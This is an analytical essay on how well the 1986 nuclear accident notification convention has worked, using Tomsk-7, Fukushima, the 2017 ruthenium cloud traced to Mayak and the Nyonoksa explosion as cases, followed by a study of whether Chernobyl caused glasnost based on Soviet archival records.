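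Other networks supply measurements. National stations that record general radiation levels share their readings through a European platform, EURDEP. Laboratories that look for much smaller traces on air filters exchange results through the Ring of Five, an informal network that began in five northern European countries in the mid-1980s and now has members in 22. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, has almost 80 stations around the world that sample the air for radioactive particles, as well as seismic and sound sensors.

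| System | Who supplies the information | What a dishonest state could do |
|---|---|---|
| USIE notices | The state where the accident happened | Post nothing |
| INES rating | The same state | Rate the event too low, or not at all |
| ECURIE alerts | The state that takes protective measures | Take no measures, or stay outside the system |
| EURDEP readings | Each country's own stations | Withhold its own readings, but not its neighbours' |
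| Ring of Five | Laboratories in 22 countries | Very little, once the material has crossed the border |
| CTBTO stations | The host state, which sends data to Vienna | Stop sending from stations on its own territory |

Detectors abroad can reveal a release but seldom give early warning. Most European laboratories change their air filters once a week, usually on a Monday, according to *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019). A cloud can therefore pass over a country before anyone there knows. Distance also makes the source harder to locate. The state responsible usually controls the most useful readings, which are those taken closest to the accident.

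### Tomsk-7 and Fukushima

On 6 April 1993 a tank exploded at Tomsk-7, a secret Siberian site where Russia extracted plutonium. The blast released plutonium and fission products, including about half a terabecquerel of ruthenium-106. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second.) The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in the Reprocessing Plant at Tomsk* (1998) reports contamination up to 28 kilometres away.

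Russian officials announced the accident promptly, so it came to light without a foreign detector. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear-Waste Blast Revives Russian Fears* contrasted this with the silence after Chernobyl. Officials were less frank about the damage. The Atomic Energy Ministry first said that the explosion had affected only 1,000 square metres around the plant, then within a week raised the figure to 120 square kilometres, according to Womack (1993) in *Russia revises scale of Tomsk damage*. Moscow television had already given 200 square kilometres on 8 April, according to JPRS (1993), an American government digest of foreign media, and later studies use that figure. Bellona (2003), a Norwegian environmental group, reports that the accident ranked at level 4 on the event scale. Russia also admitted a three-member IAEA team to the site. One member told reporters that the damage to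 the environment was very low, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toxic Damage Low in Blast*.

The convention covered the plant despite its military purpose. But the contamination stopped hundreds of kilometres short of any border, so Russia probably had no duty to notify anyone.

The duty to notify was much clearer at Fukushima, in Japan. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut power to the nuclear station's cooling systems, and over the next few days three reactors melted down and released large amounts of radioactive iodine and caesium. Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the first day, before the main releases. It could hardly have hidden the accident, since television showed the first reactor building exploding on 12 March and sensors across the Pacific detected the fallout within about a week.

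Japan was slower to acknowledge how bad the accident was. Its regulator rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March and level 5 on 18 March, and did not raise it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, until 12 April. The delay was partly because nobody could get near the reactors to find out how bad the damage was. In early April the plant's owner released thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan mostly complied with the convention, but it would very likely have told the world about the accident without one.

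### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On Monday 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five that it had found ruthenium-106 on an air filter. Later that day Czech, Austrian and Norwegian laboratories reported it too, at concentrations of 1 to 10 millibecquerels per cubic metre of air. These were at least a hundred times the smallest amount such laboratories can typically detect. Ruthenium-106 is a fission product with a half-life of about a year. Monitoring stations had not found it in the global atmosphere since Chernobyl, not even after Fukushima, so there was no background level to separate from the new readings.

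Within two days the Swiss, Austrian and Norwegian authorities had published notices. On 7 October the IAEA asked 43 member states in the region for their measurements and whether they knew of a source. It collected about 400 results, according to *Ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from the French nuclear regulator, ASN. Masson and colleagues later put together more than 1,100 air measurements. The highest, 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, came from Zimnicea in southern Romania on 30 September and was still harmless. But they estimated the total release at about 250 terabecquerels, nearly 500 times the ruthenium released at Tomsk-7.

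Several possible sources were fairly easy to rule out. A reactor accident would have released many other fission products, but the filters held almost nothing but ruthenium. Medical sources of ruthenium-106 are far too small. A satellite burning up on re-entry would have left more ruthenium at high altitude than near the ground, but mountain stations in Austria, Bulgaria and Greece recorded less than nearby lowland stations. A few filters also held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days and would have decayed in a satellite's power source. Romania had the highest readings but could not have been the source, because the cloud came from the east and reached many Romanian stations at once, on a front about 600 kilometres wide.

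The remaining possibility was a plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel. The only nuclear facility in the region the air had come from is the Mayak complex in the southern Urals, where the waste tank had exploded in 1957. Masson and colleagues traced air masses back from Zimnicea at three-hour intervals, and two of the paths passed very close to Mayak, on 25 and 26 September. The Russian weather service, Roshydromet, had itself described winds at that time carrying air from the southern Urals towards the Mediterranean.

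### How the modelling worked

Tracing air masses back from a single station is a weak method, since many places lie along each path. Most studies of the release therefore used inverse modelling, which combines all the measurements. Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues (2025), in *Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, set out the basic equation:

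φᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ Sⱼ

Here φᵢ is the measurement at station *i*, Sⱼ is the amount released at a given place and time *j*, and Mᵢⱼ is the share of that release that the weather would have carried to the station. Researchers calculate M from weather records, often by running an atmospheric model backwards in time from each detector. They then look for the place, time and amount that best reproduce the readings, including those from stations that found nothing. A non-detection can rule out a location as well as a detection can.

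Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, describe how the French radiation protection institute, IRSN, used such a method during the event and quickly found that the southern Urals were the most likely origin. Later studies, using different models, mostly reached the same conclusion. Their estimates of the amount released range from some hundreds of terabecquerels to about 1,000, with most of the release between 24 and 26 September. Van Leuven and colleagues instead used 30 measurements of ruthenium that had settled on the ground or come down in rain, all taken more than 1,000 kilometres from Mayak. These also located the source, though less precisely than air measurements would.

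The models are less good at identifying a single plant. ENSREG's *Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the European Union's nuclear regulators, places the source between the Volga and the Urals but says the data could not establish the exact location. The case for Mayak rests on the models and on the fact that no other plant in the region could have released the ruthenium.

The ruthenium itself also points to Mayak. Its mixture of isotopes suggested that the fuel had left a reactor only about two years earlier, whereas reprocessing plants normally wait at least three. Mayak had an order for a small and very powerful cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have been much easier to make from recently discharged fuel, and it cancelled the order shortly after the release. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017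 atmospheric release*, compared a contaminated air filter from Vienna with four filters from before and after the release. The stable ruthenium isotopes on the contaminated filter matched spent fuel from a VVER, the Russian version of the pressurised-water reactor, which Mayak routinely reprocesses. They did not match fuel irradiated to make plutonium for bombs. This finding rests on one filter, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

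### Russia's denial

The Russian account changed as more measurements came out. On 9 October the regional authorities in Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk ruled out any release from their territory. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, said that only one station in Russia, in St Petersburg, had found ruthenium, TASS reported. On 21 November Roshydromet disclosed that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September. At Argayash, within 20 kilometres of Mayak, a filter that ran until 1 October had recorded 46 millibecquerels per cubic metre. According to Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group, the only reading from near Mayak in the IAEA's October summary came from Yekaterinburg and showed no ruthenium. The laboratory may not have analysed the Argayash filter by then, although it had held it for some time.

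Rosatom maintained that there had been no incidents at any of its sites. In December a senior Mayak official took what Bellona (2017) called a small step towards admitting that the ruthenium might have come from his plant, but Rosatom continued to deny it. In July 2019 the corporation said there had been "no reportable events", in a statement quoted at length in World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. This is slightly narrower than "no incidents" and would allow for an accident too small to report, though the difference in wording may be unintended.

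Rosatom's *FSUE Mayak Production Association is not the source of the exceeded content* points out that readings were much higher in Romania, some 3,000 kilometres away, than in the Urals. But the stations had run their filters for different lengths of time. If a cloud passes in a day, a filter that runs for a week takes in mostly clean air, which dilutes the result. Many Romanian stations changed their filters every few hours, so their readings were diluted less. When Masson and colleagues recalculated every reading for the same seven days, the Romanian values no longer stood out.

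The lack of heavy contamination around Mayak is harder to explain. Rosatom says that such a release would have set off alarms at the plant, and that an independent laboratory examined 250 workers and found no excess exposure. A French group took eight soil samples, none closer than about 16 kilometres to the plant, and only one contained an unusual amount of ruthenium. The usual reply is that eight samples can easily miss a narrow plume, and that scientists do not fully understand how ruthenium behaves when it escapes as a gas. Measurements at the site could have settled this, but the Russian regulator gave no positive answer when ENSREG asked if they were possible.

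Instead, the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences invited foreign experts to join a commission, which met in January and April 2018. According to Hopp and colleagues, the commission agreed that roughly 100 terabecquerels had been released, but not on where the release had come from. It had thus accepted that a large nuclear accident had happened, but as of August 2025 no country had declared the release.

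### Why nobody established a breach

The evidence against Mayak is circumstantial but strong. That evidence alone does not show that Russia broke the Notification Convention, which covers only releases that could matter for radiological safety in another state. The IAEA judged the concentrations across Europe to be of very low radiological significance, so Russia could admit the accident and still argue that it had no duty to report it.

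The best reply is that the duty to notify under the convention depends on what a release *could* do. On the night of the accident, nobody at the plant could have known that the cloud would thin out harmlessly, and the border with Kazakhstan is only about 200 kilometres away. According to the Associated Press' *Russia named as likely source of Europe radioactivity spike* (2017), IRSN said that an accident of this size in France would have led the authorities to set up a perimeter to check health and food. A cautious government would therefore probably have sent a notice.

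The stricter trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed in 1986 would not have helped, since Russia announced no emergency measures.

Nobody could decide the question. The IAEA could ask its members whether they had had an accident, but it had no right to inspect when all of them said no. No government appears to have used the convention's dispute procedure, and none had suffered enough damage to make using it worthwhile. In a statement that Chemycal reposted, the German environment ministry said only that it expected Russia and the IAEA to help establish the cause quickly.

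Even the data were hard to obtain. The IAEA marked its table of measurements "free for public use" but posted it on USIE, which only registered users can open. When the campaign group WISE asked the Dutch regulator for a copy, the regulator refused, saying that releasing it could cause international tensions. WISE reports that a Dutch court later granted access.

Much the same thing happened on a smaller scale in June 2020, when Swedish and Finnish stations found traces of ruthenium and other fission products. The Swedish ruthenium reading was about a hundred thousand times lower than the one at Zimnicea. Every state that replied to the agency said it knew of no event that could explain the traces, according to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in Europe* (2020). No state would have had a duty to report at that level, but the episode shows that an enquiry can achieve little when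 it relies on the answers of the states concerned.

### Nyonoksa and the military exception

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed at least five nuclear engineers. The defence ministry reported an explosion the same day but said radiation was normal, although the nearby city of Severodvinsk had recorded a brief rise. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that the test had involved "isotope power sources". The Moscow Times (2019) reported that doctors who treated the injured said nobody had warned them their patients were victims of a nuclear accident.

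That description of the device matters legally because an accident with a reactor falls under the convention, but Russia could choose whether to report one with an isotope battery in a missile. Many foreign analysts thought the device was a small reactor for a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Fission isotopes pointed to a reactor accident, according to an entry later in August in a running log kept at the University of Vienna (2019). If so, the weapons exception did not apply. Russia could still have argued that the release was too small to matter abroad, and judging by the published readings, it would probably have been right.

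The Nyonoksa accident suggests that the nuclear powers' voluntary declarations of 1986 have little effect when an accident involves a secret weapon. Russia disclosed very little beyond the deaths and the presence of radioactive material, which it probably could not have hidden for long.

Four CTBTO stations had detected the explosion. To learn what had escaped, analysts needed particles from the air, and the stations best placed to collect them were in Russia. On 10 August the two nearest, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. The Independent reported that Russian officials told the CTBTO they were having "communication and network issues". After 13 August two more stations stopped transmitting, bringing the total to four of the seven operating in Russia. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the defence ministry,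 which had carried out the test, also ran the stations.

Arms Control Wonk's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that four failures within days, on or near the possible path of the cloud, are hard to put down to chance, although a network fault at one station would be unremarkable. Anne Pellegrino, an American non-proliferation researcher, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording but not passed on the results. The head of the CTBTO later said that Dubna and Kirov were working again and sending the data they had missed. Russia had broken no binding rule by interrupting the data, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force.

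### Nuclear sites in the war in Ukraine

Russian forces occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks in 2022 and have held the Zaporizhzhia nuclear station, the largest in Europe, since March of that year. The states that negotiated the 1986 convention assumed that each country would control the plants on its own territory. Because the convention applies to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", an accident at Zaporizhzhia could arguably oblige both Ukraine, as the lawful sovereign, and Russia, as the occupier, to give notice, and each would have a motive to blame the other.

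Ukraine has readily reported attacks on its nuclear sites because foreign attention helps its cause, but it cannot always find out what is happening at them. Ukrainian staff kept working under Russian control at occupied Chernobyl, and CyNews' *Capture of Chernobyl NPP*, a strongly partisan Ukrainian commentary, warned that the state might lose its source of reliable information. It also accuses Russia of breaking the convention over both the ruthenium cloud and Nyonoksa, but neither charge is proven, for the reasons already given.

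The most useful source at Zaporizhzhia has been a team of IAEA experts stationed there since September 2022. They can report what they see and hear without waiting for either government. According to the agency's 295th update on the war, reproduced in Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, they heard gunfire on 5 June 2025, apparently aimed at drones attacking the station's training centre, and then explosions. Four months earlier a drone had set fire to the structure that encloses the ruined Chernobyl reactor, and the agency published an account the same day. Neither attack caused a release that would have triggered the convention. The experts are not stationed at Zaporizhzhia under the convention, and they depend on the Russian occupiers for access to the plant.

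### Why states report accidents

For the fortieth anniversary in April 2026, the IAEA said that Chernobyl had led to binding agreements and greater transparency (ANSA, *Chernobyl marked a turning point for nuclear safety*, 2026). The agreements exist, but it is harder to find a case in which they led a government to disclose an accident it wanted to keep quiet.

Russia announced the Tomsk-7 explosion although it probably had no duty to and nobody abroad had detected it. It most likely did so because officials in 1993 were under pressure from parliament, the press and local people. Japan had strong reasons to report the Fukushima accident and could not have hidden it. Both governments would probably have acted the same way without the treaty.

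Foreign measurements seem to have had more effect on reluctant governments, but that effect has been limited. In 2017 Roshydromet published its ruthenium readings after much of Europe had detected the same isotope, and Russia still denied that any of its plants was the source. Moscow had behaved in much the same way over the Korean airliner in 1983. Measurements work best against a state that would be embarrassed by exposure, and Russia was evidently willing to accept a good deal of disbelief.

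The treaty makes a more modest contribution by giving a willing government a contact point to call, a list of what to report and a way to reach every other party at once. This probably makes honest reports faster and fuller. The treaty also gave the IAEA a recognised role in asking 43 states about the ruthenium, though it could not make them answer truthfully.

These few cases support only a cautious judgement. A small accident that a state kept hidden would not appear among them, and few people study routine reports that went smoothly. As far as outsiders can tell, no release since 1986 has been both dangerous to other countries and under the control of a government that wanted to conceal it.

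## Whether Chernobyl caused glasnost

Many writers credit Chernobyl with turning glasnost from a party slogan in early 1986 into something close to a free press by 1990. Gorbachev encouraged this view in *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (2006), an essay for the twentieth anniversary. He called the accident perhaps the main cause of the Soviet collapse, more so than perestroika, his own programme of economic and political restructuring. The Japan Times (2006) printed the phrase as "perhaps the real cause", and The Moscow Times' *In Photos* (2026) quoted it in that form on the fortieth anniversary.

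Whether the accident brought openness is a separate question from whether it brought down the Soviet state. The first is easier to test, because we know fairly well what the Soviet press could print before April 1986 and what it printed afterwards.

### The competing accounts

In the best-known account, Chernobyl was the turning point. In an essay reposted by DiaNuke as *Chernobyl, not Peristroika, Caused Soviet Union Collapse* (2012), Gorbachev writes that the disaster "opened the possibility of much greater freedom of expression" and that he came to divide time into before and after it. Serhii Plokhy, a Harvard historian of Ukraine, sees the accident as central to what followed, including glasnost, according to Gulf News' *Serhii Plokhy*. Others date the change more precisely. Taylor (2013), in *Glasnost v. Glasnost’*, cites Miller, who thought Gorbachev was a changed politician from his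 television address of 14 May 1986, and Medvedev and Chiesa, who claimed that the leadership curbed the censors around 10 May, about when the first newspaper correspondents reached Chernobyl.

A second group of writers holds that glasnost was already policy and that the accident sped it up. McNair, whom Taylor quotes, wrote that Chernobyl "delivered a fatal blow to 'Brezhnevian' journalism", but dated the start of the reform to Gorbachev's election a year earlier. The Ukrainian historian Natalia Baranovska, cited by Geist, argued in 1996 that the disaster hastened Gorbachev's reforms. The CIA's analysts had reached much the same view by December 1987. In the CIA paper they described glasnost as "only in its infancy" at the time of the accident and thought Gorbachev had exploited the bad publicity abroad to extend it. Writers in this group disagree about how willingly he did so. Daniels and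 Weiner think the accident forced openness on the leadership, while Piotrowski and Silver think it let reformers push through changes they had already planned.

Other writers see Chernobyl as a failure of glasnost. Bohlen pointed out in 1988 that while Western newspapers printed charts explaining radiation doses, Soviet ones printed soothing comments from Ukrainian doctors. Pryce-Jones argued that Gorbachev would never have given his television address if the West had not detected the fallout. If they are right, Soviet citizens learned the truth about Chernobyl only when elections, a bolder press and national movements in the republics forced its disclosure between 1989 and 1991.

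Marples does not fit neatly into any of these groups. He said in an interview for the University of Alberta's *Chernobyl’s legacy led to fall of Soviet Union, improved safety* (2020) that the accident "more or less killed off the Soviet system". But the article traces the protests that sped up the collapse to contamination maps that newspapers printed in 1989, three years after the explosion. The accident could therefore have been hugely important even if the authorities handled it in the old way for years.

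Each account implies a different pattern of evidence. If Chernobyl was the turning point, openness should have increased sharply on many subjects in mid-1986, and Gorbachev should have begun saying things he had not said before. If it only accelerated an existing policy, the same trends should be visible before April, and reformers should have used the accident as an argument in disputes already under way. If it showed that glasnost was hollow, information about Chernobyl itself should have stayed secret until people outside the leadership could demand it, whatever the press printed about other subjects.

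Gorbachev used the word glasnost often at the party congress two months before the explosion, and promised there "radical transformation in all spheres of our life", as Taylor quotes him. This contradicts one version of the turning-point account, given in the Baltic Times' *Explosive end to denial*, which describes a new openness after the accident that Gorbachev "eventually labeled" glasnost. Even in his 2006 essay, Gorbachev calls glasnost "already established" by April 1986 and writes that the accident showed how important it was to continue the policy. On the narrower question of glasnost, his essay therefore supports the second account better than the first.

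### What Gorbachev remembered

Gorbachev's essay is also a defence of his conduct. He writes that the Politburo met on "the very morning of the explosion" and that its members generally agreed to release information openly as they received it. Archival records do not support this. According to the National Security Archive, the diary of Politburo member Vorotnikov shows that the leadership formed the government commission that Saturday morning, so some leaders must have consulted each other. But the full Politburo first discussed the accident on Monday 28 April, when its members did agree to publish a statement.

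Gorbachev seems to have dated a real agreement two days too early. This may be an honest mistake after twenty years, but it removes from his account the period when Moscow knew about the accident and kept quiet.

His other details vary in accuracy. He claims that the leadership had no information for a day and a half, which is close to the 30 hours the commission took to report how serious the accident was. He dates the first report in *Pravda* to 28 April, although TASS released its announcement only at nine that evening. He also recalls that members of the commission ate local food and went without respirators, and he offers this as evidence that nobody was hiding anything. It is fairly good evidence that the men at the site underestimated the danger in the first days, but it has no bearing on the following weeks, when the leadership received regular figures and kept most of them secret.

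### May to August 1986

For the first two weeks the Soviet press behaved much as it always had, so if glasnost was already established, it did not yet cover disasters. TASS had announced a 1979 mine explosion in Ukraine the day after it happened, sooner than it announced Chernobyl and in about as much detail. CIA analysts thought the early handling of Chernobyl resembled that of the Korean airliner shot down in 1983. A former Soviet journalist told a Western interviewer that alarming reports reached his office steadily on the second day, but that he and his colleagues could print only what TASS sent them.

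In mid-May, after Gorbachev's address, the press began printing far more about the accident than it had about any earlier nuclear accident, though it had printed little about those. Taylor cites Tatu, who wrote that information now reached journalists with little censorship. This was true of some subjects. Journalists could describe the firemen's bravery, the confusion of the evacuation and the failings of local officials, but they could not print radiation maps or hospital statistics.

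Taylor argues that this was glasnost exactly as Gorbachev then meant it. He draws on Becker, who wrote that Gorbachev wanted to return to Lenin's idea of a press that criticised faults to serve the party's goals, within limits the party set. Gorbachev told editors in 1987 that glasnost did not mean they could publish anything they liked. It was meant to "strengthen socialism and the spirit of our people".

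Taylor's test case is *Soviet Life*, a magazine the Soviet government published for American readers. In February 1986 it ran seven pages on the safety of nuclear power, in which Nikolai Fomin, Chernobyl's chief engineer, promised that automatic systems would shut down the reactor "even if the incredible should happen". In June it printed Gorbachev's address in full. For the next year it followed the official account and never mentioned the February article. A magazine for foreigners is weak evidence of what Soviet citizens could read, although Taylor maintains that the domestic press followed the same line. But his point about the word "glasnost" is sound. Much of the dispute over whether Chernobyl was a success or a failure for glasnost comes from judging the press of 1986 by what the word meant in 1989.

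Gorbachev's remarks to his colleagues that summer are better evidence of his thinking than his memoirs. In *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986*, Chernyaev (1986) recorded him saying that the Soviet side should tell the leaders of the allied parties everything honestly at their coming meeting in Budapest, "and not what our newspapers have written so far". Three weeks after his own television address, he was admitting that Soviet newspapers had misled their readers. He proposed being candid with allied leaders, whose countries were building reactors to Soviet designs, but did not suggest correcting the newspapers.

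On 3 July he told the Politburo that "openness would be a great victory for us" and that secrets would harm the Soviet side itself. One reason he gave was that the West already knew the facts. According to Chernyaev, he also ruled out hiding the truth from the public. This is stronger than anything he is known to have said to the Politburo about the accident in April. But others were already judging their own conduct by glasnost. Dolgikh, the party secretary for energy, admitted that they had not acted in the spirit of the February congress because they had run into the "super-secretiveness" of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. This is what we would expect if the second account is right that the reformers had a policy of openness before the accident, and the accident gave them an example of what happened without it.

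The sinking of the passenger liner *Admiral Nakhimov* in the Black Sea at the end of August was the first large test of Soviet openness after Chernobyl. Soviet media reported it promptly and blamed gross negligence. The government dismissed the responsible minister and prosecuted the captain and his deputy, and the press reported that too. Over the following year the media were equally quick to report a train collision that killed 40 people and explosions in Ukrainian coal mines. TASS had also been quick in 1979, but now readers learned how the disaster had happened and which officials had been punished. Tarasulo, another writer in Taylor's survey, thought that it became easier to write about accidents, earthquakes and floods after Chernobyl, and the coverage of the sinking supports this view.

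The new practice did not extend to political unrest, which helps to show what was driving it. When riots broke out in Alma-Ata, the capital of Kazakhstan, in December 1986, the authorities imposed a news blackout, followed by biased coverage. Davis and Kelley, whom Taylor cites, found the same pattern in the early 1988 crisis over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region disputed by Armenians and Azerbaijanis. The leadership had learned that hiding an accident could do it more harm than admitting it, but had not accepted that citizens had a right to news that threatened its authority.

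### Sakharov's release and the January plenum

In December 1986 Gorbachev telephoned the dissident Andrei Sakharov and told him he could return to Moscow from Gorky, where the authorities had confined him since 1980 for opposing the war in Afghanistan. At a Central Committee plenum in January 1987, Gorbachev proposed secret ballots and a choice of candidates in some elections. Both steps came within nine months of Chernobyl and took glasnost well beyond the reporting of accidents.

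The timing fits the turning-point account, but it would also fit almost any other cause at work in 1986. Sakharov's exile had nothing to do with nuclear power, and his release removed a long-standing embarrassment in relations with the West. The plenum dealt with how the party chose its officials, which Gorbachev had been complaining about since he took office.

Zubok makes the best case for a link between Chernobyl and glasnost in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*. He describes Gorbachev leaping from the accident to the conclusion that the whole system was sick and needed another revolution. In September 1986 Gorbachev remarked that Russians would need a new Chernobyl every day to wake them up. Zubok considers this reaction typical of Gorbachev and rather unfair to the nuclear industry, one of the few parts of the Soviet economy with world-class achievements. If Zubok is right, the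 accident made Gorbachev more impatient. It is harder to show that it led him to reforms he would not otherwise have tried.

The CIA's analysts thought they had found a more direct link between Chernobyl and glasnost. They quoted a closing speech in which Gorbachev said that openness and criticism protect the party from political errors, and that "the price of these errors is known to all of us". They had no doubt that he was referring largely to the Chernobyl cover-up. He may have been, but the remark would apply at least as well to the Stalin and Brezhnev years, which he was then beginning to discuss more freely.

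### What stayed secret

Evidence of what the leadership kept from the public came out mainly through Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and Soviet parliamentary deputy from Zhytomyr, 86 miles from Chernobyl. She had been trying to document official lies about the accident since 1986. As she recounts in an essay for the National Security Archive, deputies received the secret protocols of the Politburo's Operational Group only after the failed coup of August 1991. That December she saw people loading the deputies' archives into cars and feared she would never see the protocols again. An official told her she could copy them only with permission from the organisation that had classified them, the Communist Party, which had by then been banned. She copied them at the offices of *Izvestia* instead, then took the original of the first protocol and left the copy in the safe. She published the protocols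 in 1992.

According to these records, 3,454 people were in hospital on 6 May 1986, of whom 367 had radiation sickness. By 12 May, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment, of whom 345 had symptoms of radiation sickness. On 14 May Gorbachev told television viewers that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. His figure was a little low but plausible, though viewers could not tell from it that doctors had admitted about ten thousand other people.

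On 8 May the Ministry of Health raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Yaroshinskaya believes this is why hospitals soon discharged most of their patients. The dates support her only weakly, because the number in hospital was still rising four days after the change, and many of those admitted for examination would have gone home anyway. Her point about the secrecy is stronger, because people in the contaminated districts could not judge an assurance that their exposure was within the limits without knowing that the ministry had just raised those limits.

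The authorities treated food the same way. A document attached to the protocol of 22 August recommended mixing contaminated meat with ten times as much clean meat in sausages and tinned food, and distributing it as widely as possible across the country. Diluting the meat may well have kept each person's dose low, but nobody asked the people who ate it for their consent. A deputy prosecutor-general later told Yaroshinskaya that between 1986 and 1989 the affected zones had produced 47,500 tonnes of meat and 2 million tonnes of milk contaminated above the limit.

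The delay before the public learned something depended heavily on what it was.

| Information | When the leadership had it | When Soviet readers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| There had been an accident | 26 April 1986 | 28 April 1986 |
| Cases of radiation sickness | 6 May 1986 (367) | 14 May 1986 (299) |
| The report for the IAEA | August 1986 | A 20-page summary in technical journals, November 1986 |
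| Maps of the contamination | July 1987 at the latest | 1989 |
| Total number in hospital | May 1986 | Apparently 1992 |
| Higher permitted doses | May 1986 | Apparently 1992 |
| The Politburo's discussion of the reactor's design | July 1986 | 2000 |

During 1987 the authorities became less open about Chernobyl while the press grew bolder about other subjects. In April, two journalists complained in the weekly *Moscow News* that information was getting harder to obtain and that the authorities were withholding from the public what they had told the IAEA. The foreign ministry had promised that the July trial of the plant's managers would be open, but officials barred foreign reporters on the second day. CIA analysts suspected that the court wanted to keep testimony about the reactor's design flaws out of the news. The poet Boris Oleynik said that he had repeatedly tried to publish his objections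 to building more reactors at Chernobyl, but that the central press had refused him.

Yet for the first anniversary Soviet audiences could see the documentary *Warning*, in which a health worker from Pripyat said that managers had emergency plans but did not even tell people to shut their windows. In June the magazine *Yunost* printed letters accusing local officials of criminal irresponsibility. Soviet citizens could therefore hear a good deal about who had behaved badly in April 1986, though they still could not learn how contaminated their own village was.

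Sakharov tried to widen these limits in November 1988, when he wrote to Gorbachev about the obstruction of *Chernobyl Notebook*. He also protested against excluding the public from decisions on nuclear energy and, according to the National Security Archive, insisted that citizens should know "all the circumstances" of the disaster. Sakharov was a leading symbol of glasnost, yet nearly two years after his own release he still had to ask Gorbachev, who had introduced the policy, to allow a book about Chernobyl.

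The maps, published in 1989, showed contamination over 155,000 square kilometres, according to the University of Alberta, which gives the affected share as 40 per cent of Belarus and 14 per cent of Ukraine. Those shares add up to more than 155,000 square kilometres, so the figures probably use different definitions of contamination. The news caused panic and anger. The contested elections took place in the same year, and it is not clear whether public pressure forced the release of the maps or the maps created the pressure. Most likely each contributed to the other, but neither had been possible in 1986.

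Given these dates, the second account best explains the growth of glasnost in general. The policy existed before the accident, and Chernobyl gave its supporters a strong argument and probably changed how the press reported disasters. But the third account is largely right about Chernobyl itself. In 1986 the government told citizens only what suited the leadership, and it released most of the information they needed for their own safety only from 1989. The turning-point account could still be true of Gorbachev's private convictions, for which there is the least evidence.

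The authorities kept the waste-tank explosion in the Urals from the public for over thirty years, and it had no visible effect on the openness of Soviet life. It was smaller than Chernobyl, and its fallout did not set off alarms abroad, but it still suggests that a nuclear disaster does not produce glasnost on its own. Chernobyl mattered as much as it did partly because glasnost had already begun.

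### How the accident could have changed policy

Chernobyl may have changed what Gorbachev believed, though he seems to have already thought that honest criticism would make the Soviet system work better. The historian Kate Brown, quoted in Hot Air's *Did Chernobyl cause the Soviet Union to collapse?* (2013), thinks he really did imagine an honest discussion of the country's problems in the press and workplaces. The article adds that he probably expected openness to grow gradually, and that Chernobyl was too sudden and frightening to fit that plan. This seems a fair reading of his remarks in June and July, but Gorbachev also had good reason, then and later, to present himself as converted to candour by the accident.

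Chernobyl's effect on Gorbachev's power over the ministries is easier to document than its effect on glasnost. Three elderly members of the Central Committee who were rumoured to be connected with the disaster retired in 1986: Altunin, the head of civil defence, in the summer; Aleksandrov, the president of the Academy of Sciences, in October; and Slavsky, the minister of Medium Machine Building, in November. The party expelled 27 officials, and a new Ministry of Atomic Energy took over the running of the power stations. Before the accident, it would have been very hard for any general secretary to attack the men who had built the Soviet bomb.

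But this leverage did not lead directly to openness. Though weakened, the ministries went on withholding data and resisting critical films, and the closed trial protected them as well as the leadership. Gorbachev also could not remove everyone he might have wished to. Shcherbitsky, who did not favour glasnost, kept his post in Ukraine despite rumours that Gorbachev wanted to use the accident against him.

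The loss of public trust gave the reformers an argument that even cautious officials could accept. Several articles in *Pravda* pointed out that a lack of full information had encouraged harmful rumours, and the journalist Fedor Burlatsky argued that the media's early silence had cost the regime credibility. The CIA paper contains plenty of evidence for this. Around the first anniversary, more than 25,000 people in Kiev asked for full medical check-ups within several days. The Ukrainian health minister complained that some people wanted a blood test every ten days, three times as often as doctors advised, and that many still would not open their windows. Once people had caught the government in one lie, they doubted it even when it told the truth. But their distrust did not force the government to publish more. For two years it responded mainly with reassurance and new clinics, and described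 the public's fear as "radiophobia".

Organised protest was harder to ignore, and it began before the maps appeared. CIA analysts received reports of demonstrations in Lithuania in June 1986 against building another Chernobyl-type reactor. That month, some 300 Estonian conscripts at the clean-up reportedly stopped work after hearing that their tour would last six months instead of two, and people demonstrated in Tallinn in their support. Older resentment of Moscow's rule lay behind both protests. Many in the Baltic republics saw the conscription of reservists, most of them non-Russian, as ethnic discrimination.

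Protest appeared more slowly in Ukraine and Belarus, although the fallout there was far worse. The analysts found little evidence of street demonstrations in either republic by the end of 1987. Opposition came from writers and scientists. In April 1987 about 60 members of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences signed a petition against completing the fifth and sixth reactors at Chernobyl. A Moscow weekly was reportedly about to publish it when the government shelved the two reactors. In December 1986 a newspaper in Belarus printed letters demanding to know why the authorities had not evacuated children from certain towns. By November 1987 the government had given up a nuclear plant near Minsk, a decision Legasov attributed to public opposition.

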